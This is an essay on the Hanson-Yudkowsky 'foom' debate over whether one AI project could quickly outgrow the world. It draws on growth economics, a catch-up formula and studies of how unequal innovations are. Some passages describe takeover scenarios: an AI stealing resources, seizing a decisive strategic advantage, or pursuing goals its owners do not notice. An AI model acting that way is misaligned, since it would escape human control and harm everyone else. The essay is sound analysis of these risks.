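# Lumpy or Distributed Innovation: The Economist's Case Against a Local AI Takeoff

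## What a local AI takeoff is, and the economist's objection

A local AI takeoff is a hypothetical event in which one artificial intelligence project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world combined. Some writers call it "foom". The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that a smart machine could repeatedly make itself smarter in an "intelligence explosion". Whoever controlled such a project, or the AI itself if nobody did, could impose their aims on everybody else.

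The rival view is a distributed transition, in which AI greatly speeds up growth but the gains are spread over many firms, countries and systems. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former computer researcher, has defended a version of this view since 2008. In November and December of that year, he debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias with his co-blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two debated again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street, and in 2013 the institute published both exchanges as a free e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

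The dispute continues. The editor's introduction to Ramez Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) describes belief in a "fast takeoff" as widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

### Speed, concentration and harm

Yudkowsky expected AI to make a fast and local jump in capability at some point, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He used "foom" to mean an AI "way the hell smarter than anything else around", able to deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology, building machines at the scale of molecules, which the AI might get by ordering custom proteins over the internet with a 72-hour turnaround.

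Ten days after giving that definition, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard-of.

Hanson later described the scenario as he understood it in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016). In it, a small team with a single AI finds a big innovation in the AI's software architecture, meaning its general design rather than the particular things it knows. This innovation lets the team and its AI find several related ones. Together, these make the AI better than the rest of the world, including all other AIs, at stealing resources or at innovating. The AI uses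 that advantage to gather resources until it outweighs the world economy, and the whole process takes days to months. This is a higher bar than the one in Yudkowsky's wording, because an AI could be smarter than anything else and still be much less capable than everything else combined.

Most discussions of takeoff conflate how fast AI progress is, how concentrated it is, and how much harm it does. The usual measures of speed don't measure concentration. Ajeya Cotra's *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms hard to pin down and prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world would make in each calendar year. Either measure could show a very fast takeoff even if dozens of companies shared the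 work and the proceeds.

Hanson thinks something like that is quite possible. He has suggested that the next great shift in growth would take a few years at most and leave the world economy doubling every week to month, which is faster than most people who reject foom would accept. Yudkowsky wrote that most critics objected to the word "fast", while Hanson objected to "local". Accordingly, the motion at Jane Street was mostly not about speed. It held that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry had controlled of theirs. Yudkowsky led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it. Hanson took little comfort from the swing, since he thought contrarians usually win such debates.

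Hanson's scenario of brain emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, gives the clearest picture of a fast but distributed transition. He expected dozens of groups to try to make one once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first emulation would probably be too expensive to be of much use, and the winning project would then have to push its costs below human wages, mostly through many small savings. He could not see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. It might earn trillions, and its home country might even dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but the whole world economy would soon speed up. A distributed transition could therefore still be very unequal, since Hanson denies only that one project would end up with nearly everything.

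Whether an AI takeoff would be local is a separate question from whether it would be harmful, so rejecting a local takeoff does not imply safety. When Hanson titled a post about how far one competitor might outrun the others "Friendliness Factors", Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than all its rivals could still be benevolent. In 2011 he made the converse point, that a takeoff shared among many AIs might still leave behind everyone with a biological brain. Hanson would partly agree. Richard Hanania, introducing his interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* (2023), reports Hanson's view that artificial life will eventually rule the planet and will probably not be very similar to us.

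### The odds in 2008

On 18 November 2008 Hanson posted "Setting the Stage", a summary of his and Yudkowsky's positions. They agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it "friendly". They also agreed that it might come either from programmers writing it by hand or from brain emulation, but Hanson thought emulation was more likely to arrive first, while Yudkowsky favored hand-coding.

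Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance under 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it over 10%.

The second number is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view, although Yudkowsky's printed reply corrected him only about who had invented the idea and did not dispute the figure. It is also a minimum, with no upper limit given. The difference between 1% and 10% matters less in practice than the heat of the debate suggests, because an event of this size deserves attention at either probability. Hanson said as much in 2011, when he called the scenario possible and said he was glad that somebody was working on it. But he worried that such a dramatic story would draw attention away from more likely ones.

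Developers train today's leading systems on data rather than "hand-coding" their abilities line by line, so neither route on the 2008 list describes them well. The 2008 estimate applies to these systems only if the reasons behind it do. Hanson evidently thinks they do, since he again gave a figure below 1% in Hanania's interview, this time for a fast takeoff that ends the world. That is a narrower event than the 2008 one, which did not require a catastrophe.

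Hanson and Yudkowsky reached their odds by different methods. Hanson relied on concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on many cases, and he thought that anyone proposing newer concepts had to show why they were better. Yudkowsky distrusted extending a trend after its causes had changed. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had held while human engineers did the thinking, and he saw no reason to expect the same pace once much faster minds took over. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the mathematician Olle Häggström described Hanson as the more inductive thinker and Yudkowsky as the more deductive. He found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book but was not sure that either was right.

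### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson had opened the exchange a week earlier with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. Tools help people make other tools, and sometimes they do so in a circle, where A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. When the circle is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while. UberTool has found a promising set and asks a venture capitalist for millions to fund a burst of mutual improvement. It may sell some minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It will emerge only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries.

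The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify the investment. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the chance was even that large. He noted that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

He then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 published a plan for using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thought. Engelbart understood early that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, and he had a detailed idea of what they would look like. His skilled team worked on the plan for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and email.

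Engelbart never claimed that his team would take over the world, and it came nowhere near it. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. His tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

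The case is evidence against the idea that having the right key ideas first is enough. Yudkowsky, however, found the comparison between a mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the mouse lacked what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work, because a better mouse does little to improve the brain that has to invent the next one.

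Häggström put rough numbers on this. If writing takes up 2% of research time, even a perfect word processor can save no more than 2%, and the loop soon dies out. If 90% of the research happens inside an AI's own thinking, making that part instantaneous would, by the same reckoning, speed up research tenfold, and the remaining tenth would then limit the speed. The AI might find ways to speed up that tenth too, but Häggström wondered why nobody could have said the same of word processors, and he was not sure that Yudkowsky had conclusively answered. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about tools that assist human researchers, but much weaker evidence about a system that does most of the research itself.

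### Three things that can be lumpy

What matters most here is how "lumpy" innovation is, to use Hanson's word. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting* (2019) describes lumpy progress as coming in large chunks rather than in a slower, steadier stream. The best competitor may finish far ahead of the next if a few crucial choices determine how good a product is, but luck tends to even out over thousands of small choices.

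This lumpiness in innovations is what Hanson usually means by the term, but tasks can be lumpy too. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several systems would be much less efficient. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discusses a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as a large collection of narrow services, often from separate firms, with no single agent in charge. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected that a single general agent would outperform the collection at most tasks once somebody could build one. Hanson replied, drawing on the economics of the firm, that companies do better to make something themselves when it needs tight coordination with their core decisions, or when a workable contract with a supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected industry to consolidate into a few giant monopolies,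 but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms would not grow that large.

Resources can also be lumpy, as when one project holds a large share of the money or computing power. Hanson listed differences in resources among the factors that let one competitor get ahead of another, along with the tendency of earlier wins to lead to more wins.

These ideas are easy to confuse. A single model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions is evidence that many mental tasks go well together in one system, but not that its developer has found something its rivals lack, since several companies may sell such models at once. A company may also lead because it owns more computers, without having made a great discovery. But a local takeoff in its original form assumes a project that starts small, without a large stock of computers, so the takeoff has to begin with a lumpy innovation.

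### What the objection needs

Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, agreed with Hanson in *My Superintelligence Skepticism* (2013) that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in a decentralised way, with no dramatic advantage for the first mover. He added no argument for decentralisation, however, and was surprised that Hanson accepted the idea of superintelligence at all. He argued that clever people do not generally get cleverer, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. The first reason is weak, because programmers can rewrite a program, whereas a psychologist cannot rewrite her own neurons. On the second, Caplan does not say where the levelling off would begin.

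The argument needs four premises. First, most innovations must be small, so that no one discovery carries a project far ahead. Second, innovations must leak to rivals through publication, sale, copying, staff moves or theft, which UberTool's plan depended on preventing. Third, intelligence must advance by small steps, as other technologies do, rather than through a single insight that unlocks everything. Fourth, when AI starts to improve AI, the whole field must benefit, because a feedback loop confined to one project could turn a slight lead into a widening one.

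The premise that innovations leak quickly supports the objection more than the premise that they are small. Fast enough leakage could prevent a local takeoff even if some discoveries were very large, provided rivals caught up before the leader could use its lead. With small innovations alone, luck would average out among equal rivals, but a project with more resources or a tighter feedback loop could keep pulling ahead in small steps.

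## Why one project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world

The best-known account of a local takeoff is in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his scenario, a single project builds a system that starts with roughly the abilities of one human adult with ordinary tools. After a "crossover", the system's own work accounts for most of its further improvement, and it eventually matches the intellectual capability of all humanity. Bostrom thought this climb would more likely take minutes to years than decades. He expected that the first project to complete it would become a "singleton", a power with no rivals, because the next project might well be years behind.

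Hanson replied on his blog the same year. Bostrom's graph shows the capability of the rest of the world as a flat line, which makes sense only if the project shares none of its innovations and nobody else's tools improve much in the meantime. But everyone else is trying to innovate too, with vastly more people and money. A project that starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can overtake the rest only by growing faster than all of them combined. Hanson could not see what would let it innovate that fast, and he complained that Bostrom had assumed such an advantage without arguing for it.

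Better software may help people write still better software and design cheaper hardware, but this feedback alone doesn't give one project an advantage over the rest of the world. If the software helps outsiders nearly as much as it helps the project, everyone speeds up together and the project gains little on them.

Hanson also doubted a local takeoff because he saw intelligence as an average ability over many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised parts. A system that innovates better than the world across a wide range would need better versions of thousands of parts, which seemed to him far more than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons could produce. He compared the takeoff story to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about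 in the town square. One can reject this view of intelligence and still accept the point about growth, which is largely arithmetic.

### How long it takes to overtake the world

Let r be the project's capability divided by that of the rest of the world. If the project grows at a constant rate gp and the rest of the world at a constant rate gw, then after time t

r(t) = r0 × exp((gp − gw)t)

where r0 is the starting ratio. The project draws level when r reaches 1. If it starts at one millionth, r has to double about 20 times, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly a million.

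If the project doubles its capability every month while the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years, the project catches up with the rest of the world in about 20 months. The rest of the world grows by only about 8% in that time. But if enough of the project's innovations leak for the rest of the world to grow at 90% of the project's rate, the project gains ground at only a tenth of its own growth rate, and catching up takes about 200 months, or more than 16 years. If the rest of the world grows at 99% of the project's rate, it takes over 160 years.

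Even the 200-month figure is unrealistic, because the rest of the world would have doubled about 180 times by then, and physical limits would surely have stopped everyone's growth long before. The 90% case describes a distributed transition, in which the whole world doubles every five weeks and the leader remains small by comparison.

A project's starting share matters much less than how much faster it grows than the rest of the world. Starting with a thousandth of the world's capability, a thousand times more than in the example, would only halve the time it needs, because its capability would still have to double ten times relative to the world's.

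The formula also shows when shared feedback is harmless. If it adds the same amount to both growth rates, the gap between them doesn't change. If it multiplies both rates by the same factor, a project already growing slightly faster will pull ahead sooner in calendar time, but the world will have doubled as many times by then as it would have without the feedback.

All this assumes that capability is a single quantity and that growth rates are constant. A project whose growth rate kept rising could overtake the world in less than 20 months, though whether AI that improves AI would cause this is a separate question. The project may also not need to reach parity, since a smaller share could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take control. And if it could steal, it might not have to out-innovate anyone, because theft raises r both by adding to the project's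 resources and by subtracting from everyone else's.

### The price of secrecy

To keep the rest of the world growing slowly, the project must not share its innovations. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which funds the team's next piece of work and lets other people build on the improvement. A secretive project gives up that revenue and the tools outsiders would have built. It also loses the small insights of outside builders and users. Hanson argued in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, that builders and users supply more of these insights than research labs do.

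The trade-off is milder than it may sound, because a secretive project can still buy whatever is on the market, and investors can fund it in place of customers for some years. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a critique on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that a superintelligent system could build its own highly productive economy from scratch. Hanson replied in the comments that a system has such powers only after it has outgrown all the others, so they cannot explain how it outgrew them. His reply seems right about the early stages, when the project still needs chips, electricity and staff from the economy it hopes to overtake.

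A small project could more easily out-innovate the rest of the world if others were neglecting research. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduced, Hanson noted that believers in a local takeoff often assume such neglect, and also assume that a few geniuses produce most progress. He granted that the world may spend too little on research, but not vastly too little, and added that most economic progress does not come from basic research.

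### What widens or narrows a lead

In "Friendliness Factors", a post in his e-book with Yudkowsky, Hanson asks a more general question. When several firms compete to make the next version of a product, such as a lawnmower or a phone, what determines how far the best will be ahead of the others? The table summarizes Hanson's answers and includes two that Yudkowsky added.

| Factor | Effect on the leader's margin | Reason |
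|---|---|---|
| Unequal resources | Widens | Better-equipped competitors perform better, and earlier wins can add to their resources |
| A prize that is cheap to seize and defend | Widens | Whoever takes it first gains a further advantage |
| Long effort before anyone keeps score | Widens | Results have more time to drift apart |
| Lumpy design | Widens | Quality depends on a few crucial choices |
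| Legal barriers to sharing | Widens | Rivals cannot use the same standards, information or inputs |
| Buyers who are very sensitive to quality, or who want what others use | Widens | One product can take most of the market |
| Very different designs (Yudkowsky) | Widens | Performance varies more |
| Recursivity (Yudkowsky) | Widens | A competitor's output quickly feeds its own further work |
| Dependence on one another's inputs | Narrows | Suppliers share in the winner's gains |
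| Information leaks and shared standards | Narrows | Rivals can see, understand and copy the best work |
| Antitrust action | Narrows | Society limits how much a few can win |
| Many separate niches | Narrows | Each competitor can survive in its own |
| More competitors | Mixed | The best is closer to the second best but further above the average |
| Shared ownership or values | Mixed | Firms mind less if another wins, but also share more information |

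Hanson gave the factors no weights, so we can't tell from the list alone whether an AI race would be close. In the formula, resources set the starting ratio, recursivity raises the project's growth rate, and leaks raise everybody else's. Yudkowsky focused mostly on recursivity, which he had found missing in Engelbart's mouse, and on how earlier wins contribute to later ones. Hanson wasn't sure what recursivity meant, and he didn't see why AIs would build on their wins more than human teams with tools do.

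Hanson relied most on the argument that information leaks. He thought that farming and industry had produced much smaller differences in success than the origin of life had, mainly because information had come to leak more easily, partly through shared standards. He cited the long history of economic growth as support.

### Growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world product over the past two million years. He described that history as a sequence of "growth modes", long periods in which the economy doubled at a roughly fixed interval until a much faster mode replaced it. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 909 years, while the industrial economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier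 mode, in which the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

The IEEE Spectrum article explains why growth within a mode should be smooth. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement in one usually improves the tractor only a little. The world economy has far more parts, and Hanson could find no effect of any particular technology on its growth between 1950 and 2003. By this reasoning, even radical nanotechnology would do little more than cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was under 10% of the American economy. A new mode would need an innovation that affects nearly everything, and the best candidate was a machine that could replace human labour, since about two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

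The switch to farming made growth about 250 times faster, and the switch to industry made it about 60 times faster. IEEE Spectrum's article uses these two speed-ups to derive Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every week to month after the next switch. The hunting era lasted for nine doublings and the farming era for seven. The industrial era had already gone through ten by 2008, so another switch seemed due. If the growth of animal brains, which went through 16 doublings, was the better guide, the switch would come by about 2075.

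The forecast is much less precise than it looks. Dividing 15 years by 250 gives three weeks, but dividing it by 60 gives three months, so the article's own figures imply slower growth than its stated range. The faster figures match the model Hanson preferred in his paper, which combines an old growth mode x and a new mode y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a large a makes the switch sudden and an a near zero makes it gradual. In that model, the switch to industry is so gradual that it was only half complete in 2020, and the industrial economy's true doubling time is 6.3 years. Past speed-ups then imply a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A simpler model, which adds four exponential curves, gives anything from 0.05 to 4 years.

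The preferred model has forecast poorly. When Hanson fitted both models to data from before 1900, the simpler one predicted that the economy would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century and the preferred one predicted 22-fold. It actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model also implies that world product would double about every 13 years in the first two decades of this century, but the doubling before 2019 took 19 years. Hanson has since become more cautious. In the 2023 essay that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* criticises, he expects a transition that lasts roughly a decade and ends with the economy doubling every few months or faster.

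The doubling before 2019 comes from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which models the same history as continuous acceleration rather than a series of separate modes. In this model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy raised to the power 0.55, so an economy ten times larger grows about three and a half times faster. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small variations on one accelerating curve. If nothing interrupts it, the curve reaches infinity, with a median estimate of 2047. Roodman did not take that literally, but he argued that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than the steady growth of the past two centuries. Hanson had tested a simple curve of this kind, and it fitted much worse than his modes, with an average error of 10% against 1.8%. Roodman's version allows for random shocks,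 and most of the historical data fall near the middle of its predicted range.

Another great speed-up is plausible on either reading, but we can't infer from either who would own the proceeds, because a world total doesn't show whether one project or a million firms produced it.

### Whether transitions have become more equal

In his blog post *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), Hanson compared how much the first movers gained from each transition. The first many-celled organisms were probably a tiny lineage, but their descendants came to dominate much of life on Earth. The gains from the key human innovation were also very unequal, since at several points a few thousand individuals at most seem to have given rise to everyone now alive. The gains from farming were less unequal because locals learned to farm fast enough to survive, and incoming farmers seem to have contributed only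 20% to 50% of the later population in Europe, Africa and Bali. For industry, Hanson put Western Europe's relative gain in number of descendants at less than 2.5-fold.

Counting descendants is a poor way to measure inequality in the last case. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in income, and one of his readers objected that what matters is inequality in power. European states ruled much of the world by 1900 without replacing most of its people. The trend towards equality between farming and industry is therefore weaker than the population figures suggest, although no single workshop or city came close to ruling the world in either transition.

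The next day, in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson offered three explanations for the trend. First, fewer generations now pass in each doubling of the economy, so one lineage has less time to crowd out the others. He warned that this depends on the length of a generation, and that AI would probably reverse the effect because a program can be copied in minutes. Second, people have become better at sharing information. When a group can't learn from its neighbours, a new insight spreads only as those who have it displace those who don't. Third, competitors who depend on one another find it harder to displace one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on outsiders.

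A reader replied that farming and factories are hard to hide, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and sell only the use of it. This is the most serious objection to extending the trend, because Hanson relied most on information sharing to explain it. If AI innovations spread more slowly than farming methods did, the next transition could be more unequal than the last. How quickly AI developers have matched one another's advances is therefore better evidence than what happened to Neolithic villages.

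### Brains of constant speed

Yudkowsky distrusted trends whose causes had changed. His distrust extended to growth modes as well as Moore's law, because all the growth in Hanson's data since the first humans came from brains that ran at about the same speed.

Yudkowsky developed the point in the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then start running on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after that 9, the next 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe that literally, because real research has to wait for experiments and factories, and computing has physical limits. But he thought research would clearly speed up, since at a millionfold speed a year of thinking takes 31 seconds. Economists call this kind of objection the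 Lucas critique. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that a trade-off between unemployment and inflation had shifted once the Federal Reserve stopped holding inflation down.

He also distrusted the choice of comparison. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) he called the problem "reference class tennis". Hanson compared AI with farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law, and a commenter on LessWrong put it among beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Each comparison led to a different prediction. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* raises the question of how to tell when such comparisons apply. We know not to use the usual pace of economic transitions to judge whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York could wipe out humanity, because we understand what bombs do.

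Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky ranked changes in the thinking process itself above other inventions, so his theory seemed to predict that the arrival of human culture had sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. In Hanson's data, the three speed-ups are of similar size. Yudkowsky replied that growth is a bad measure of how well a process innovates. For example, a new breed of wolf that hunts better but needs more food may leave fewer wolves than before. Hanson then asked how Yudkowsky could be confident in ideas that he could not connect to the historical record.

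Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the pace of growth. Much faster researchers should do faster research, and a few past transitions aren't enough to predict the next doubling time to within a few weeks. Hanson conceded much of this in 2008, when he put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half. But the objection doesn't refute his main argument, because faster minds raise the growth rate of everyone who has them. They help one project overtake the world only if the others lack them for long enough.

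How long a lead must last depends on how fast the leader grows. Suppose that rivals match the leader after six months, a delay known as the replication lag. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a six-month lead is worth about 2%. If the leader doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable as a rival that started level with it. Hanson's account of shrinking inequality allowed for this by assuming that the first mover's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, so that faster growth would also mean faster copying. That may hold if the copiers use fast AI too, but it may fail if copying has to wait for people to change jobs or for factories to deliver chips. Even with a six-month lead and monthly doublings, a project that began at a millionth of the world's capability would still be far from matching the world. It would need a lead of about 20 months,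 or 10 if it had started at a thousandth.

### Three rare traits

When Hanson restated his case in 2023, he argued that an innovation could start a local takeoff only if it were very lumpy, improved abilities across a very wide range of tasks, and were kept secret by one project for a long time despite its power. Each of these is rare among past technologies, he argued, so all three together must be rarer still. The catastrophe as he describes it also requires the system to become an agent with its own goals, those goals to change radically as it grows, and its owners not to notice. Here too he put the chance well below 1%.

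One reader objected that the first two traits probably go together, because a method of self-improvement would be a huge step and would also help with nearly every task. Suppose one technology in ten has each trait. If the traits are independent, one technology in a thousand has all three. If every very lumpy advance is also broad, one in a hundred does. The argument also needs to allow for the number of attempts, because a combination found in one technology in a thousand becomes likely once a field has produced several thousand technologies.

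The difficulty of keeping major innovations secret probably supports Hanson's argument. The more improvement an innovation brings, the harder it is to use secretly and the more rivals will pay to copy it. A reader of his 2014 post offered the shipping container as an example of a simple idea that reorganised world trade without any new physics. It was broad and arguably lumpy, but nobody could have used it in secret because the boxes were in plain view at ports. However, a company can keep an AI method on its own servers, and rivals may see the results for some time before they work out how it was done.

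Hanson told the critic in the LessWrong comments that anyone who rejects his historical rates should propose another way to estimate them, not just point to uncertainty. The critic instead argued from computer science that simple and extremely capable designs exist, and asked why the path to the first of them should be long. But we cannot infer from the existence of such designs how long the path is, or whether one project would travel it alone.

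## How unequal in size innovations have been

The first premise of Hanson's argument is that most innovations are small. In a 2018 blog post, he wrote that a vast literature clearly supports this. He said that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations, and that computer science and AI had so far followed the same pattern. He allowed that much value had sometimes come from one big innovation, citing nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

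Economists who study the costs of particular factories have mostly found what Hanson describes, but those who study the value of patents have found that a small minority of patents account for nearly all of it.

### Inventing a process and improving it

The best-known factory evidence comes from oil refining. Crude oil contains many large molecules that are little use in a car engine, so refiners "crack" them into smaller ones to make gasoline. *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (Enos, 1962) covers nine commercial cracking processes from 1913 to the mid-1950s. The first, the Burton process, heated oil under pressure in batches, and workers had to shut the equipment down every day or so to clean it. Four continuous processes, including Tube and Tank, replaced it in the early 1920s. In the 1930s the French inventor Eugene Houdry introduced a process that used a catalyst,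 a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction. Fluid catalytic cracking, which keeps a powdered catalyst in motion, followed in 1942.

Enos divided the life of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from invention to the first commercial plant. In the beta phase, engineers improve the process by building larger units, adopting advances from other industries and learning to run the plant better. He estimated how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital each process needed to supply the gasoline for a fixed amount of transport. The table gives his figures as percentages of what the first Burton plant needed.

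| Process and stage | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, first plant (1913) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Burton, after improvement (1922) | 16 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| Tube and Tank, first plant (1922) | 22 | 44 | 65 | 53 |
| Tube and Tank, after improvement (1938) | 8 | 31 | 38 | 29 |
| Houdry, first plant (1938) | 8 | 10 | 48 | 41 |
| Fluid, first plant (1942) | 1.4 | 23 | 35 | 25 |
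| Fluid, partly improved (1955) | 0.7 | 8 | 26 | 38 |

Nine years of improvement cut the labour used in the Burton process by 84%. Tube and Tank at first needed about a third more labour than the improved Burton process, but sixteen years of work cut its labour use by nearly two thirds. Over the whole period, labour per unit of output fell 140-fold. The three stretches of improvement in the table account for a factor of 34. The remaining factor of about four came from switching from one process to another and from improvements to Houdry's process, for which Enos had no figures.

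The pattern is weaker for the other inputs. Houdry's first plant needed two thirds less fuel than the best competing plants, a large gain for a single step, although it needed more raw material and capital. Still, Enos concluded that refiners generally saved more by improving a process than by replacing it.

This comparison favours improvements in one respect, because it credits a new process only with what its first plant could do, while improvements have years to accumulate. An earlier study by Enos partly corrects for this by using yearly rates. Kline and Rosenberg report in *An Overview of Innovation* that the study covered four refining processes and found that their introduction cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, while later improvements cut them considerably faster. But some of the improvement came from building larger plants, which isn't innovation in the sense that matters to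 Hanson.

Kline and Rosenberg give electricity generation as another example. A power station needed seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than 0.9 pounds in the 1960s. They could find no sudden major change behind this. Engineers had made improvements that most people would struggle to name, steadily raising temperatures and pressures as better alloys became available and improving boilers and turbines.

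A brilliant idea may also have little economic effect at first. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, a later study of the same industry, reports that fluid catalytic cracking was no more profitable than competing processes in 1942, and that its great potential emerged only through fifty years of improvements, none of them as brilliant as the original idea.

### What the factory studies leave out

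The other classic study is of rayon, an artificial silk. Hollander (1965), in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, used the chemical company Du Pont's cost records for several plants over thirty years. He attributed a very high proportion of their productivity gains to technical change, and minor technical changes accounted for about 80% of the fall in unit costs.

Du Pont, however, had obtained the rayon process from a French company in 1919, after trying and failing to develop its own. Mueller (1962), in *The Origins of the Basic Inventions Underlying Du Pont's Major Product*, recounts this in a history of the company's 25 most important new products and processes between 1920 and 1950. These and their close derivatives made up about 45% of its sales in 1948, with rayon alone bringing in about 10%. A study of costs inside the rayon plants can't measure what the original process was worth,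 because every plant in the sample already had it.

Mueller's sample has the opposite limitation, because he excluded small improvements on the grounds that different forces might produce them. But his account of cellophane allows a rough comparison between a large step and the work that followed it. Du Pont bought the rights to make ordinary cellophane, which let moisture through, and in 1924 it hired one researcher and set aside between $5,000 and $10,000 to solve the problem. By 1927 it had a moistureproof version, which made up 80% of the $74 million in cellophane sales in 1948. Between 1924 and 1950 the company spent about $24 million on cellophane research and technical development, almost all of it after 1929. Two thirds of the 1935 research budget went to improving products and processes, and none went to fundamental research.

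Du Pont spent most of its cellophane research money on the kind of improvement that Enos and Hollander describe, but one cheap early step seems to have been worth a great deal. We can't infer that most of the value came from small improvements just because most of the effort went into them.

A study of paper mills has a similar weakness. For *Informal Thinkering*, Tremblay (1998) spent five to ten working days at each of nine mills in Canada and India, interviewing staff and reading five to seven years of records. Occasional large technical changes explained little of the difference in performance between the mills. Series of smaller investments explained much more, as did a steady stream of changes not recorded as investments. But paper mills usually buy their large machines from outside suppliers, and a new machine that raised productivity equally in all nine mills would explain none of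 the difference between them, however valuable it was.

This weakness is informative about takeoff. A large innovation that a supplier sells to everybody doesn't put one competitor ahead of the others. The mills that did better got ahead through their own small changes, which were harder to buy.

### A few patents hold most of the value

Patent studies estimate how much owners gained from individual inventions. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, used surveys and interviews to value inventions from German patent applications filed in 1977. They included only patents that the owners had kept in force for the full term, until 1995, by paying just over 16,000 marks in fees. The most valuable tenth of the 772 German inventions accounted for 88% of the total value. For 222 inventions from the United States, the share was between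 81% and 85%.

Other data gave similar results. The top tenth of patents licensed by six American universities earned about 92% of the royalties. Among new companies backed by venture capital, the top tenth produced around 60% of the gains, and among new drugs, about half. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, found that the top tenth's share ranged from 48% to 93% across eight data sets. They concluded that governments should not judge a technology programme by its many failures, because a few big successes provide most of the return.

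A different method shows less inequality, but still a great deal. In many countries, owners must pay regular fees to keep a patent alive, so whether they keep paying gives some idea of what they think it is worth. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reproduces Ariel Pakes's 1986 estimates, which used this method. The most valuable tenth of patents accounted for 69% of total value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. The least valuable half accounted for between 2% and 7%.

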